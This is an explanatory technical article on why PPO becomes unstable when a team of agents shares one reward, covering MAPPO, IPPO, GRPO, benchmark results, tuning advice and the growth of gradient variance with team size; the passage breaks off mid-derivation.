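# Why PPO becomes unstable when a team of agents shares one reward, and how to fix it

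## How PPO trains one agent, and what changes when a team shares one reward

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is one of the most widely used algorithms for this adjustment. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues at OpenAI introduced it in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. Developers have since used it to train game-playing systems and fine-tune language models.

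PPO was designed for a single agent. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn in the same environment. In the cooperative case, the agents form a team, such as players on one side of a football simulation or robots carrying a load together, and all receive the same reward. PPO carries over to such teams with few code changes and often works. But it also fails in ways that never occur with a single agent, because all the agents learn from one shared reward and because each agent's environment includes others that are still learning.

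### Policy, return, value and advantage

A policy gives the probability of each action in a given state. In PPO the policy is a neural network with weights $\theta$, and $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability it gives to action $a_t$ in state $s_t$ at time $t$. The return is the sum of the rewards from some moment onwards, usually with a discount factor $\gamma$ slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The value $V(s)$ is the average return from state $s$ when the agent follows its policy. $Q(s,a)$ is the average return from state $s$ when the agent first takes action $a$ and then follows its policy. The advantage is the difference between them, $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$. If a state has a value of 6 and the average return after taking one action there is 10, that action has an advantage of +4.

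Training should raise the average return, $J(\theta)$. This average is a sum over all possible episodes, with each return weighted by the episode's probability, and changing the weights $\theta$ changes only the probabilities. The derivative of a probability equals the probability times the derivative of its logarithm, so the derivative of $J(\theta)$ is also an average over episodes, which the agent can estimate by playing. The log-probability of an episode is a sum of terms for the agent's actions and terms for the environment's responses. The environment's terms do not depend on $\theta$, so their derivatives are zero. The resulting update makes each action more likely in proportion to the episode's return.

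Two refinements reduce the noise. Rewards that arrived before an action cannot be its effects, so they drop out as well. And, as Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, explains, subtracting a baseline from the return leaves the gradient unchanged as long as the baseline does not depend on the action. With the value as the baseline, the return turns into an advantage, and the policy gradient reads:

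$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, A(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

PPO makes actions that turn out better than the policy's average more likely, and worse ones less likely. Training therefore depends on a roughly accurate estimate of the advantage, and most importantly on its having the correct sign.

### Estimating the advantage

Nobody knows the true advantage, so PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict the return from each state. After one step, the agent can compare what the critic predicted with what happened. The difference is the temporal-difference residual:

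$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at that step. A single residual is already a crude estimate of the advantage, but it relies heavily on the critic's opinion of the next state. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, proposed a weighted sum of this residual and all the later ones:

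$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}$$

The parameter $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the advantage estimate relies on the critic. Suppose an episode has two steps left, with no discount, and the critic predicts 5 for the current state. The agent's first action earns 1 and leads to a state for which the critic predicts 6. Its last action earns 4. The two residuals are 1 + 6 − 5 = +2 and 4 − 6 = −2. With $\lambda = 0$, the first action gets an advantage of +2, but only because the critic's prediction of 6 was 2 too high. With $\lambda = 1$, it gets 0, the actual return of 5 minus the predicted 5. With $\lambda = 0.5$, it gets +1.

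Low values of $\lambda$ give steady estimates that are biased by the critic's errors. High values give estimates that are right on average but noisy, because they include all the randomness in the rest of the episode. Schulman and colleagues consider bias more harmful than noise, because more data averages out noise, but a biased estimate can lead to a poor solution however much data the agent collects.

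The critic also has to keep up with the policy. Su, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping*, treat the policy and critic as one feedback loop, in which the critic's errors bias the policy's updates and every change in the policy moves the target that the critic is fitting. They prove error bounds for the pair under explicit assumptions, including a limit on how far the policy moves while it reuses a batch of data, but the bounds do not cover neural-network PPO in general. In a team, the critic's target, the expected return, also shifts whenever a teammate's policy changes.

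### The clipped objective

The policy gradient is valid only for data that the current policy produced, so in principle the agent needs fresh data after every small step. PPO gets more out of each batch by reusing it. Parallel copies of the agent run the current policy for a fixed number of steps, then the algorithm computes the advantages and makes several passes of gradient steps over the same data before collecting more. Schulman and colleagues report that with the plain objective, such reuse often leads to "destructively large policy updates".

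PPO therefore keeps track of how far each sampled action's probability has moved. The probability ratio $\rho_t$ is the new policy's probability of the action divided by the old policy's, so it starts at 1. The objective, which the algorithm maximises, is

$$L^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\min\left(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\, \hat{A}_t\right)\right]$$

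With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the clip function replaces any ratio above 1.2 with 1.2 and any ratio below 0.8 with 0.8. Suppose the old policy gave a sampled action a probability of 0.50. The table shows what happens to that sample when its advantage is +2 and when it is −2.

| Advantage | New probability | Ratio | Unclipped term | Clipped term | Objective (smaller of the two) | Effect of this sample's gradient |
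|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 0.55 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 | raises the probability |
| +2 | 0.65 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 2.4 | none |
| +2 | 0.35 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.4 | raises the probability |
| −2 | 0.45 | 0.9 | −1.8 | −1.8 | −1.8 | lowers the probability |
| −2 | 0.35 | 0.7 | −1.4 | −1.6 | −1.6 | none |
| −2 | 0.65 | 1.3 | −2.6 | −2.4 | −2.6 | lowers the probability |

For a good action, the objective is flat once the probability has risen by more than a fifth, and for a bad action, once it has fallen by more than a fifth. The minimum matters in the third and sixth rows, where the probability has moved the wrong way, perhaps because of other samples in the batch. It keeps the gradient nonzero so that the update can correct the move. A full implementation adds the critic's squared prediction error to the loss, and often a small bonus for randomness in the policy so that the agent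 keeps exploring.

In the original experiments, clipping raised scores substantially. Schulman and colleagues trained on seven simulated robotics tasks with three random seeds each, and scaled the scores so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. The version without clipping or any other penalty averaged −0.39, because of one task on which it ended far below the random policy. With clipping, the average was 0.76 at a setting of 0.1, 0.82 at 0.2 and 0.70 at 0.3.

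Clipping removes the incentive to move a probability further, but it does not strictly limit the movement. *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2019) reports ratios above 4 on almost all its benchmark tasks, against a nominal limit of 1.2. A clipped sample contributes no gradient, but all samples share one set of weights, so gradients from other samples can push its ratio further out of range. The condition for this held for 25% to 45% of the samples, depending on the task. Nothing pulls such a ratio back, as *Simple Policy Optimization* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out. Implementations therefore rely on extra measures, such as stopping early when the policy has changed too much.

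Clipping also does not directly limit changes in the probabilities of actions the agent did not sample. Suppose a policy's probabilities for three actions change from 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25 to 0.50, 0.50 and 0. If the agent sampled the first action, its ratio is exactly 1, even though the policy can no longer choose the third. More generally, Wang and colleagues prove that with three or more actions, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the standard measure of distance between two policies, can grow without limit while the sampled ratio stays inside the clipping range. The same objection arises in language-model training, where *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026) proposes a penalty on divergence in place of the clip. Anyone who judges a training run should log the actual ratios and the KL divergence, because the setting of $\epsilon$ does not guarantee that updates stayed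 small.

### Several agents, one reward

The standard model of a cooperative team is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. It consists of a set of agents, a set of states, sets of actions and observations for each agent, rules for how the state changes and which observations occur, a single reward function, and a horizon or discount factor. At each step, every agent receives its own observation, which usually reveals only part of the state, and all agents act at once. Their combined actions determine the next state and the reward $R(s, a_1, \dots, a_n)$, which the whole team shares.

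Two robots that carry a table through a door fit the definition. Each sees only through its own camera and controls its own motors, and both receive a reward of 1 when the table is through.

A solution is a joint policy, made up of one local policy per agent, that maximises the team's expected return. Because an agent cannot observe the full state, its policy generally needs its history of observations and actions, which in practice often requires a network with memory. Amato warns that policies that react only to the latest observation can be arbitrarily worse than those that use the history. Only tiny problems can be solved exactly, because the worst-case computation grows roughly doubly exponentially, compared with polynomially for the fully observable single-agent problem. Learning methods search for good local policies instead, and there are three basic ways to do this with PPO.

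### A central policy, IPPO and MAPPO

The most direct approach treats the team as one agent. A central policy receives every observation and chooses the joint action, and PPO applies unchanged. With only one learner, teammates cannot disrupt each other's learning. However, the number of joint actions multiplies with each agent, so five agents with ten actions each have 100,000 joint actions. A network can avoid listing them all by choosing each agent's action in turn, based on the earlier choices, so it evaluates only 50 options in total. The Multi-Agent Transformer works this way, and Amato describes it as a form of centralised PPO. The agents must still pool their observations whenever they act, which robots with poor radio contact, for instance, cannot do.

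At the other extreme, each agent in independent PPO (IPPO) runs PPO on its own observations and actions and the team reward, with a critic that receives only local information, and treats its teammates as part of the environment. Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020) argued in *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?* that IPPO is a serious method despite its theoretical weaknesses. The main weakness goes back to the derivation of the policy gradient, where the environment's terms dropped out because they did not depend on the agent's weights. For one member of a team, those terms include the teammates' behaviour. If the teammates' policies were fixed, the agent would face an ordinary single-agent problem, but they are learning too, so the environment keeps changing from each agent's point of view. This is called non-stationarity. Amato notes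 that decentralised policy-gradient methods still converge to a local optimum under mild assumptions, though the team may perform poorly there.

*The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* (Yu, Velu and colleagues, 2021) defines multi-agent PPO, or MAPPO, as PPO with a centralised critic, whose input includes global information that no single agent has. The policies remain local. The critic can use global information because it only supplies the baseline, which may depend on anything except the agent's own action, including teammates' observations. The critic is not used after training, so each agent can act on local information alone. This arrangement is called centralised training with decentralised execution.

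For agent $i$, with its own probability ratio $\rho_i$, the MAPPO objective is

$$L_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\min\left(\rho_i \hat{A},\; \text{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\, \hat{A}\right)\right]$$

and IPPO replaces the joint advantage $\hat{A}$ with a local estimate $\hat{A}_i$, as *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) sets out. In the basic form of MAPPO, then, every agent multiplies its own ratio by the same number. If the critic predicted 6 and the team earned 10, each agent's action in that step gets credit of about +4, whatever the action was. IPPO's estimates differ from agent to agent, and so do MAPPO's when the critic's input includes features of the particular agent, as it does in some of the versions that Yu and colleagues tested. The difference comes only from the predictions. The reward inside the estimate is still the team's, and neither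 method calculates what one agent contributed to it. A centralised critic predicts the team's result better; it does not by itself divide the result up.

Both methods usually come with parameter sharing, in which all agents use one network, often with an input that identifies the acting agent. The agents can still behave differently because their observations differ. Yu and colleagues share both the policy and the critic whenever agents have identical observation and action spaces, and find that this makes learning more efficient. Their "independent" agents also share weights, so the term refers only to the critic's input. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* therefore classes IPPO with shared parameters as centralised training. Comparing published IPPO results requires checking whether the agents share parameters. Sharing also makes clipping less effective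 at limiting policy changes, because updates on one agent's samples can push a teammate's ratio out of range.

How well MAPPO and IPPO perform, and with which settings, is a matter for the baseline experiments.

### GRPO, the relative without a critic

Teams of language models often train with another algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek introduced in 2024. A language model is a policy too: the state is the text so far, and the action is the next token, a word or piece of a word. GRPO keeps PPO's clipped ratio and drops the critic. For each prompt the model samples a group of $G$ answers with rewards $R_1, \dots, R_G$, and the advantage of answer $j$ is

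$$\hat{A}_j = \frac{R_j - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

If one of four answers is correct and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all four earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. "Group" here means the alternative answers to one prompt, not a team of agents.

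GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment for language models, calls this a crude approximation that works for shorter outputs. PPO's critic, by contrast, supplies a separate baseline for each token. A team reward creates a similar problem by giving every agent the same number, so when a team of language models trains with GRPO on a shared reward, the training signal separates neither the agents' contributions nor the tokens'. Later variants of GRPO assign credit turn by turn.

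### Three ways a team can go wrong

A shared reward can reinforce an agent's wrong action when good work by its teammates raises the reward. One agent can also do most of the work while a teammate learns to contribute little, even though the team would earn more reward if that teammate learned its part. Agents can also keep undoing each other's progress, because each is adapting to teammates whose behaviour is also changing.

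"Back-and-forth learning" is a plain description of this last failure, not an established term. Useful search terms are "non-stationarity", "oscillation" and "conflicting updates", which appear in papers on the subject.

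## Setting up a PPO baseline for a team

When a team learns badly from a shared reward, the cause may be one of these failures or just poor settings. The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), a set of small battles in which each agent controls one unit, has a hard map called corridor. In 2020 Schroeder de Witt and colleagues quoted a win rate of 0% on this map for an early version of MAPPO. Yu and colleagues later reached 100%, also using PPO with a centralised critic. A developer therefore needs a well-configured PPO baseline before blaming the shared reward.

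### The MAPPO study

PPO is an on-policy algorithm, so it discards each batch of experience after the update. Off-policy algorithms store old experience in a buffer and reuse it. Many researchers therefore expected PPO to need far more data, and most work on cooperative teams used off-policy methods. Yu and colleagues tested that expectation on four benchmarks, using a desktop machine with one graphics card. They re-implemented two competing algorithms, QMIX and MADDPG, and tuned each with a search over settings as large as PPO's. QMIX learns a value for each agent's actions and combines these into a team value. MADDPG trains each agent with a centralised critic on stored experience. Yu and colleagues used published results for the other competing algorithms.

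| Benchmark | Training steps | MAPPO | IPPO | Off-policy rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMAC, 23 maps (win rate) | up to 10 million | 84–100% | 70–100% | QMIX 9–100% |
| Google Research Football, 6 scenarios (success rate) | 25 or 50 million | 66–95% | same as MAPPO, because every agent sees the full state | QMIX 3–16%; CDS 4–94% |
| Hanabi, a cooperative card game, 5 players (average score out of 25) | up to 10 billion | 23.0 | 20.8 | SAD 22.1; VDN 21.3 |

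The fourth benchmark, the multi-agent particle environments, consists of three small navigation and communication tasks. MAPPO did about as well as QMIX on them with a similar number of steps.

PPO's data efficiency was good but not always the best. With equal numbers of samples, MAPPO matched or beat RODE, an off-policy method that assigns roles to agents, on 10 of the 14 SMAC maps for which RODE had published results. On the map MMM2, however, MAPPO won only 52% of battles with as many samples as RODE, which won 90%. MAPPO reached 91% with more training, so a low score early in training can be due to too few samples.

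The centralised critic made little difference on most SMAC maps but helped more in some larger teams. With 27 marines against 30, MAPPO won 94% of games and IPPO won 70%. In Hanabi, the two were level with two players, but MAPPO scored more than two points higher with five. All four benchmarks have discrete actions, and nearly all have interchangeable agents, so the results are less certain to apply to robots with continuous controls or to teams of specialists.

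### Five settings that decide the result

Yu and colleagues also varied five parts of the MAPPO configuration. The experiments show how each change affected the scores, but the explanations based on several agents learning at once are mostly hypotheses.

The first is value normalisation. The returns the critic predicts can change a lot as the team improves. Yu and colleagues keep a running mean and standard deviation of the returns and train the critic on standardised targets. If returns have averaged −150 with a standard deviation of 40, a return of −110 becomes a target of +1. The algorithm converts predictions back to the original scale before it computes advantages. Normalisation was critical in Spread, a particle task whose returns run from below −200 to 0. On several SMAC maps it raised the final score or reduced the variation between runs, and it never hurt. Normalisation probably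 matters more in a team, because teammates' learning also changes the critic's targets.

The critic's input matters as much as how its targets are scaled. Joining all the agents' observations gives an input that grows with the team, and it worked badly on maps with many agents. The global state that SMAC supplies did better but fell short on difficult maps, probably because it omits details such as which agent the prediction is for and which actions that agent can take. Combining the global state with the agent's own observation gave strong results, and removing duplicated features helped further on a few maps.

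Agents that die mid-battle need separate treatment because the team keeps earning reward without them. Yu and colleagues replace a dead agent's critic input with zeros plus the agent's identifier. This worked clearly better than either keeping the ordinary state or dropping the samples after death. Dead agents account for only about a fifth of the time steps on most maps, which is too few for the critic to learn their unusual inputs well.

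PPO should reuse each batch of data less when training a team than when training one agent. In single-agent continuous control, practitioners typically split each batch into 32 or 64 mini-batches and pass over it tens of times. On SMAC, 15 passes consistently produced a worse policy than 5 or 10, especially on MMM2 and corridor. Splitting the batch into four made MAPPO fail on every map selected for that test, whereas leaving it whole gave the best result on 22 of 23 maps. Yu and colleagues suspect the cause is non-stationarity, since every extra pass changes all the agents' policies further. They recommend at most 10 passes on hard tasks and 15 on easy ones.

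The clipping range also loosely limits this drift. A range of 0.05 slowed learning on several maps but gave consistently high and steady final results, while 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 often ended lower. Yu and colleagues advise staying below 0.2, but their own main SMAC runs used 0.2 on all but three of the maps for which they list settings, so their advice is better treated as a range to search than as a strict limit.

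Batch size is the last of the five. In nearly every task, Yu and colleagues found a batch size below which MAPPO performed poorly. Larger batches brought little further gain and sometimes made learning less efficient, since the same experience was used for fewer updates. Small batches are especially risky for teams because the noise in each agent's gradient grows with the number of teammates.

### Independent critics in StarCraft

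The evidence for IPPO is almost as strong, and it isolates the effect of clipping. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues reported median win rates of 80% on corridor, 60% on 6h_vs_8z and 90% on 3s5z_vs_3s6z, all hard SMAC maps, and IPPO beat QMIX on all three. When they removed clipping from both the policy and the critic, IPPO performed poorly on all six maps in that test. A lower learning rate did not fix this, so clipping does more than slow learning. They suggest that clipping suppresses the occasional update that would wreck the team's coordination.

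They also replaced the local critics with critics that saw SMAC's full state, and the results on hard maps became substantially worse. Based on Yu and colleagues' test of critic inputs, the likely reason is that the full state lacked information about the individual agent. This would explain the apparent contradiction with the MAPPO study, since a poorly designed central critic can be worse than a local one.

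### Where PPO did badly in 2021

A broader comparison is less favorable to PPO. In *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (2021), Papoudakis, Christianos and colleagues ran nine algorithms on 25 tasks with five random seeds each. They gave on-policy algorithms ten times as many samples as off-policy ones, reasoning that simulated data are easy to generate and on-policy updates are fast. The scores therefore show how well PPO can perform when data are plentiful.

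PPO did best in a simulated warehouse, where robots earn a reward only after delivering a requested shelf. With four robots in the smallest warehouse, MAPPO scored 49.4 and IPPO 31.8, while QMIX barely learned at 0.3. Elsewhere PPO fell behind:

- In a foraging task where four agents collect five food items on a large grid, MAPPO scored 0.70 and IPPO 0.67, against 0.95 for MAA2C, a simpler method with a centralised critic, no clipping and a single pass over each batch.
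- In Tag, where a team chases a prey, MAPPO scored 18.5 and IPPO 19.4, against QMIX's 31.2.
- On the StarCraft maps 3s5z and MMM2, IPPO scored 13.4 and 11.4, against MAPPO's 20.4 and 17.8.

In two small matrix games, other algorithms struggled as well as PPO. In one of them, the penalty game, two agents each choose one of three actions. They score 10 if one picks the first action and the other picks the third, and 2 if both pick the second. They receive a penalty if both pick the first or both pick the third, and every other combination scores 0. The best possible total over 25 rounds is 250, and all nine algorithms essentially reached it when there was no penalty. With a penalty of 25 or more, all nine settled at about 50, the total when both agents always pick the second action. When the penalty is 25 and a teammate still chooses at random, the first action has an average reward of (−25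 + 0 + 10)/3 = −5, while the second averages 2/3. Better PPO settings alone are unlikely to fix this kind of failure.

### Where MAPPO and IPPO stand now

Both methods are still serious baselines in recent comparisons, but neither is best on every task. Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2025), in *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, compared eleven algorithms on tasks without opponents, and MAPPO was among the most consistent. It did best on the larger of two tasks in which agents stand on pressure plates to hold doors open for each other. It also trained quickly, averaging 12 hours on the warehouse tasks, compared with 46 for QMIX.

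However, MAPPO failed badly on some tasks. In one layout of the cooking game Overcooked, it scored 0.3, while MAA2C scored 487.8. In a cooperative version of Pong, MAPPO scored 13, while QMIX and a decentralised version of the Multi-Agent Transformer reached about 200. In harder versions of the warehouse, three newer methods outperformed it, including HAPPO, a PPO variant that updates the agents one after another. Papadopoulos and colleagues used default settings for MAPPO and did little tuning, so the low scores may reflect the configuration as much as the algorithm. They still show that MAPPO with default settings can fail completely on a task that MAA2C, a closely related algorithm, can learn.

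Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026) give the most useful recent comparison of MAPPO with IPPO in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*. They tuned both methods, gave every agent its own network and ran ten seeds per scenario. The median difference favoured MAPPO in 29 of the 32 scenarios where they compared the two, though often by very little. The gaps were largest for simulated robots in which different agents control different joints. IPPO did better in two-player Hanabi.

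*TABX* (Lee, Oh and Lee, 2026) explains part of this variation, using battle scenarios that differ in how much an agent can learn from its own view. Where enemies started out of sight, a centralised critic predicted returns much more accurately than a local one. Where local views were sufficient, it had little or no advantage, and IPPO beat MAPPO in three of eight scenarios. Across the experiments, larger critic errors were associated with lower returns (a correlation of −0.82). The gap between MAPPO and IPPO can also be large in applications. In *CoRe-MARL* (2026), a study of redistributing resources between service centres, MAPPO finished with an average return of −5.7 and IPPO with −17.8.

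When agents can pool their observations as they act, PPO with separate local policies is no longer the best-performing method. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning is a Sequence Modeling Problem* (2022), the Multi-Agent Transformer outperformed MAPPO on almost all tasks. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Selective State-Space Models* (2024) treated that transformer as the state of the art and introduced a faster-learning successor that matched or outperformed it on 18 of 21 tasks. If the agents can communicate freely, the comparison should include a model of this kind.

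### A set-up procedure

1. Check the measurements before the algorithm. The developer who wrote *How to stabilize your runs in MARL* found that the logging code left out agents that survived a whole episode and counted others twice. The post recommends fixing every random seed and confirming, with one environment on an ordinary processor, that the same run gives the same trajectory twice.

2. Start from moderate settings. The values below draw on several studies, so they are a point from which to search and not a recipe that anyone has tested as a whole.

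| Setting | Start with | What the studies used |
|---|---|---|
| Discount γ and advantage parameter λ | 0.99 and 0.95 | the same values in all three sets of experiments |
| Learning rate | 0.0005 | Yu and colleagues used this on SMAC; Tessera and colleagues mostly chose 0.001 |
| Passes over each batch | 5 | 5 to 15 in Yu and colleagues' SMAC runs; 2 or 4 in Tessera and colleagues' tuned runs |
| Mini-batches | 1 | more can work when the batch is large |
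| Clipping range | 0.1 | Tessera and colleagues chose 0.1 over 0.2 on all their StarCraft-like maps |
| Batch | 3,200 environment steps | Yu and colleagues used this on SMAC and the particle tasks, but 100,000 in Hanabi |
| Bonus for randomness (entropy coefficient) | 0.01 | from 0 on StarCraft-like maps to 0.04 in Overcooked |
| Limit on gradient size | 0.5 | Schroeder de Witt and colleagues used 0.5; Yu and colleagues used 10 |

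The right number of mini-batches depends on the batch size. Tessera and colleagues split their batches into four on StarCraft-like tasks, against Yu and colleagues' advice, but each mini-batch still covered 4,096 environment steps, more than the whole SMAC batch in the earlier study. A good baseline also normalises the critic's targets. It standardises advantages over the whole batch, because Schroeder de Witt and colleagues got worse results when they standardised them separately for each mini-batch.

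3. Run both critics. Give the MAPPO critic the global state together with the agent's own features, and keep IPPO as a check. If IPPO wins clearly, the central critic's input deserves suspicion first.

4. Share one network, with an agent identifier, if the agents have the same observations, actions and kind of job. On MMM2, Yu and colleagues won 91% of battles with shared networks and 13% with separate ones; on the easy map 1c3s5z the difference was less than a point. Sharing lets every agent learn from its teammates' experience, so part of the gap may be a shortage of data. For agents with different bodies or roles, try separate networks. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning is a Sequence Modeling Problem*, the example is a simulated cheetah, where training the agent that moves a foot on a thigh's experience can harm it. If the roles are unclear, run both versions with the same number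 of environment steps.

5. Use at least three seeds while tuning and ten for a conclusion. On one hard SMAC map, MAPPO's median win rate was 84% with a standard deviation of 34 points, so two or three runs could suggest almost anything. Tessera and colleagues evaluated after every 5% of training and reported the average of the middle half of the scores with a confidence interval. Plot each seed as well, and report final performance. Papoudakis and colleagues reported the best point in training, a measure that would hide a later collapse.

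6. Rule out ordinary causes of failure before suspecting the shared reward.
   - Critic error: if predictions remain poor, check the target scaling, the inputs and the handling of agents that have left the episode.
   - Missing memory: Tessera and colleagues found that recurrent networks, which carry information from one step to the next, significantly improved results in 16 of 37 scenarios, including every particle and StarCraft-like one.
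   - Oversized updates: if the logged probability ratios or KL divergence jump, reduce the passes, the clipping range or the learning rate, and try a larger batch.
   - Too little exploration: in two scenarios by Lee and colleagues, agents lost reward until they landed a first hit. A stronger randomness bonus was enough in one, while the other called for an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar states.
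   - Too short a run: extend a few seeds well beyond the planned budget before calling a plateau final.

If the team's training still stalls or collapses across seeds, the shared reward may well be responsible, and tests on the failing run can narrow down the cause.

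## How a shared reward reinforces wrong actions

A shared reward can reinforce an agent's wrong action for two reasons. The first is noise. The team may do well despite the agent's mistake, which gives the mistake a positive advantage, but these errors cancel over many samples. The second is that the advantage measures how well an action works with the teammates' current behavior. While the teammates are still learning, an action that the best possible team would use can have a low advantage, so even accurate advantages estimated from plenty of data can lead to a poor joint solution.

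### Lucky mistakes

Suppose ten agents each choose right or wrong with probability 1/2, and the team reward is the number of right choices. The average reward is 5, so a perfect critic gives a baseline of 5. An agent that chooses wrong still gets a positive advantage if at least six of its nine teammates choose right, which happens in 130 of the 512 equally likely combinations of their choices, or about 25%. The advantage is zero in another 126 combinations and negative in the remaining 256, so PPO discourages the wrong choice only half the time. Similarly, an agent that chooses right gets a negative advantage about 25% of the time.

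The part of the reward that comes from the teammates' choices is spurious reward: the agent receives it because of what others did. It does not bias the update, because it is unrelated to the agent's own choice. Let $L$ be the teammates' luck, meaning the number of them who chose right minus the expected 4.5. A right choice has an advantage of $L + 1/2$ and a wrong choice $L - 1/2$. If the policy has a single weight that sets the log-odds of choosing right, the derivative of the log-probability is +1/2 for a right choice and −1/2 for a wrong one. Multiplying the two gives each step's contribution to the gradient:

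- after a right choice, $\tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{L}{2}$
- after a wrong choice, $\tfrac{1}{4} - \tfrac{L}{2}$

The agent's own effect contributes +1/4 every time, in the correct direction. The luck is added as often as it is subtracted, so it averages to zero. But the luck gets larger as the team grows, while the agent's own effect stays the same.

| Agents | Wrong choices with a positive advantage | Average advantage of a wrong choice | Standard deviation of that advantage | Steps needed before the noise in the average gradient is no larger than the signal |
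|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 10 | 25% | −0.5 | 1.5 | 9 |
| 100 | 42% | −0.5 | 5.0 | 99 |
| 1,000 | 47% | −0.5 | 15.8 | 999 |

An agent in a team of 100 needs eleven times as many steps as one in a team of ten to get an equally reliable gradient. Learning is also less steady in the larger team. With a batch of 100 steps, an agent's average gradient points the wrong way in fewer than one in a thousand batches in a team of ten, but in about one in six in a team of 100.

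PPO can make this worse because it reinforces the same accidents each time it passes over a batch. The errors cancel exactly only in the first gradient step of an update, when every probability ratio is 1. After that, clipping removes only some of the samples. Standardising the advantages does not help, because although it keeps their overall size constant, the agent's own share of a standardised advantage still falls from about 0.32 with ten agents to 0.1 with 100.

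The noise also depends on how randomly the teammates act. A teammate who chooses correctly half the time adds 0.25 to the variance of the team reward, and one who chooses correctly 95% of the time adds less than 0.05. The shared reward therefore reinforces wrong actions most often early in training, when all the agents are still exploring.

### How the noise grows with the team

In most tasks, an agent's action also affects later events, and these add noise of their own. Kapoor, Freed and colleagues (2024), in *Assigning Credit with Partial Reward Decoupling in Multi-Agent Proximal Policy Optimization*, derive how this noise grows for a team of $M$ agents whose total reward is the sum of individual rewards. Let $\hat A_{ij}$ be the estimated effect of agent $i$'s action on agent $j$'s future reward. Because agent $i$ should maximise the total, its gradient estimate from one sample contains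 the sum of these effects:

$$\hat g_i = \nabla_{\theta_i} \log \pi_i(a_i \mid s) \sum_{j=1}^{M} \hat A_{ij}$$

For a given state and joint action, the gradient of the log-probability is fixed, so all the variance comes from the sum. The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus twice the covariance of every pair:

$$\text{Var}\Big(\sum_{j} \hat A_{ij}\Big) = \sum_{j} \text{Var}(\hat A_{ij}) + 2\sum_{k<j} \text{Cov}(\hat A_{ij}, \hat A_{ik})$$

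If each of the $M$ terms has variance $\sigma^2$ and every pair has correlation $c$, the variance of their sum is $\sigma^2\,(M + M(M-1)c)$. This grows linearly with team size, as $M\sigma^2$, when the terms are uncorrelated, and quadratically, as $M^2\sigma^2$, when they are perfectly correlated.

Kapoor and colleagues use the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to replace each covariance with its largest possible value. The resulting bound grows quadratically with the number of agents, not "roughly linearly" as they write, because there are $M(M-1)/2$ pairs. With equal variances, the bound is $M^2\sigma^2$. The actual variance can still grow linearly, but only if the correlations are negligible. Even a correlation of 0.1 raises the variance for 100 agents from $100\sigma^2$ to $1{,}090\sigma^2$. Positive correlations are likely in many team tasks, since one event, such as losing a battle, changes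 everyone's later reward.

Even with this correction, larger teams still need larger batches. Kapoor and colleagues connect this to Yu and colleagues' finding that PPO needs large batches in multi-agent tasks. Kapoor and colleagues' remedy, partial reward decoupling, removes the terms for teammates whom the agent's action does not affect.

This derivation holds the joint action fixed, so it leaves out the noise in the ten-agent example, which comes entirely from what the teammates choose at the same moment. Kuba, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, analyse that noise exactly. They compare two gradient estimates for agent $i$. One uses $Q(s, a)$, the value of the joint action that the team actually took. The other uses $Q_i(s, a_i)$, the value of agent $i$'s action averaged over everything its teammates might have done. Both are correct on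 average. In a given state, the first has a larger variance by

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \nabla_{\theta_i} \log \pi_i(a_i \mid s) \rVert^2 \,\big(Q(s,a) - Q_i(s,a_i)\big)^2\right]$$

The second factor is the square of the teammates' luck. In the ten-agent example, the squared derivative is 1/4 and the average squared luck is 9/4, so the extra variance is their product, 9/16.

To see how it grows, Kuba and colleagues split the advantage of a joint action into one term per agent. They take the agents in any order and measure what each action adds, given the actions before it:

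$$A(s, a_1, \dots, a_n) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} A^i(s, a_1, \dots, a_{i-1}, a_i)$$

The agents draw their actions independently in a given state, so each term averages to zero whatever the earlier actions were. The terms are therefore uncorrelated, and their variances simply add up. Over a whole episode, the extra variance is at most

$$(n-1)\,\frac{(\epsilon B_i)^2}{1-\gamma^2}$$

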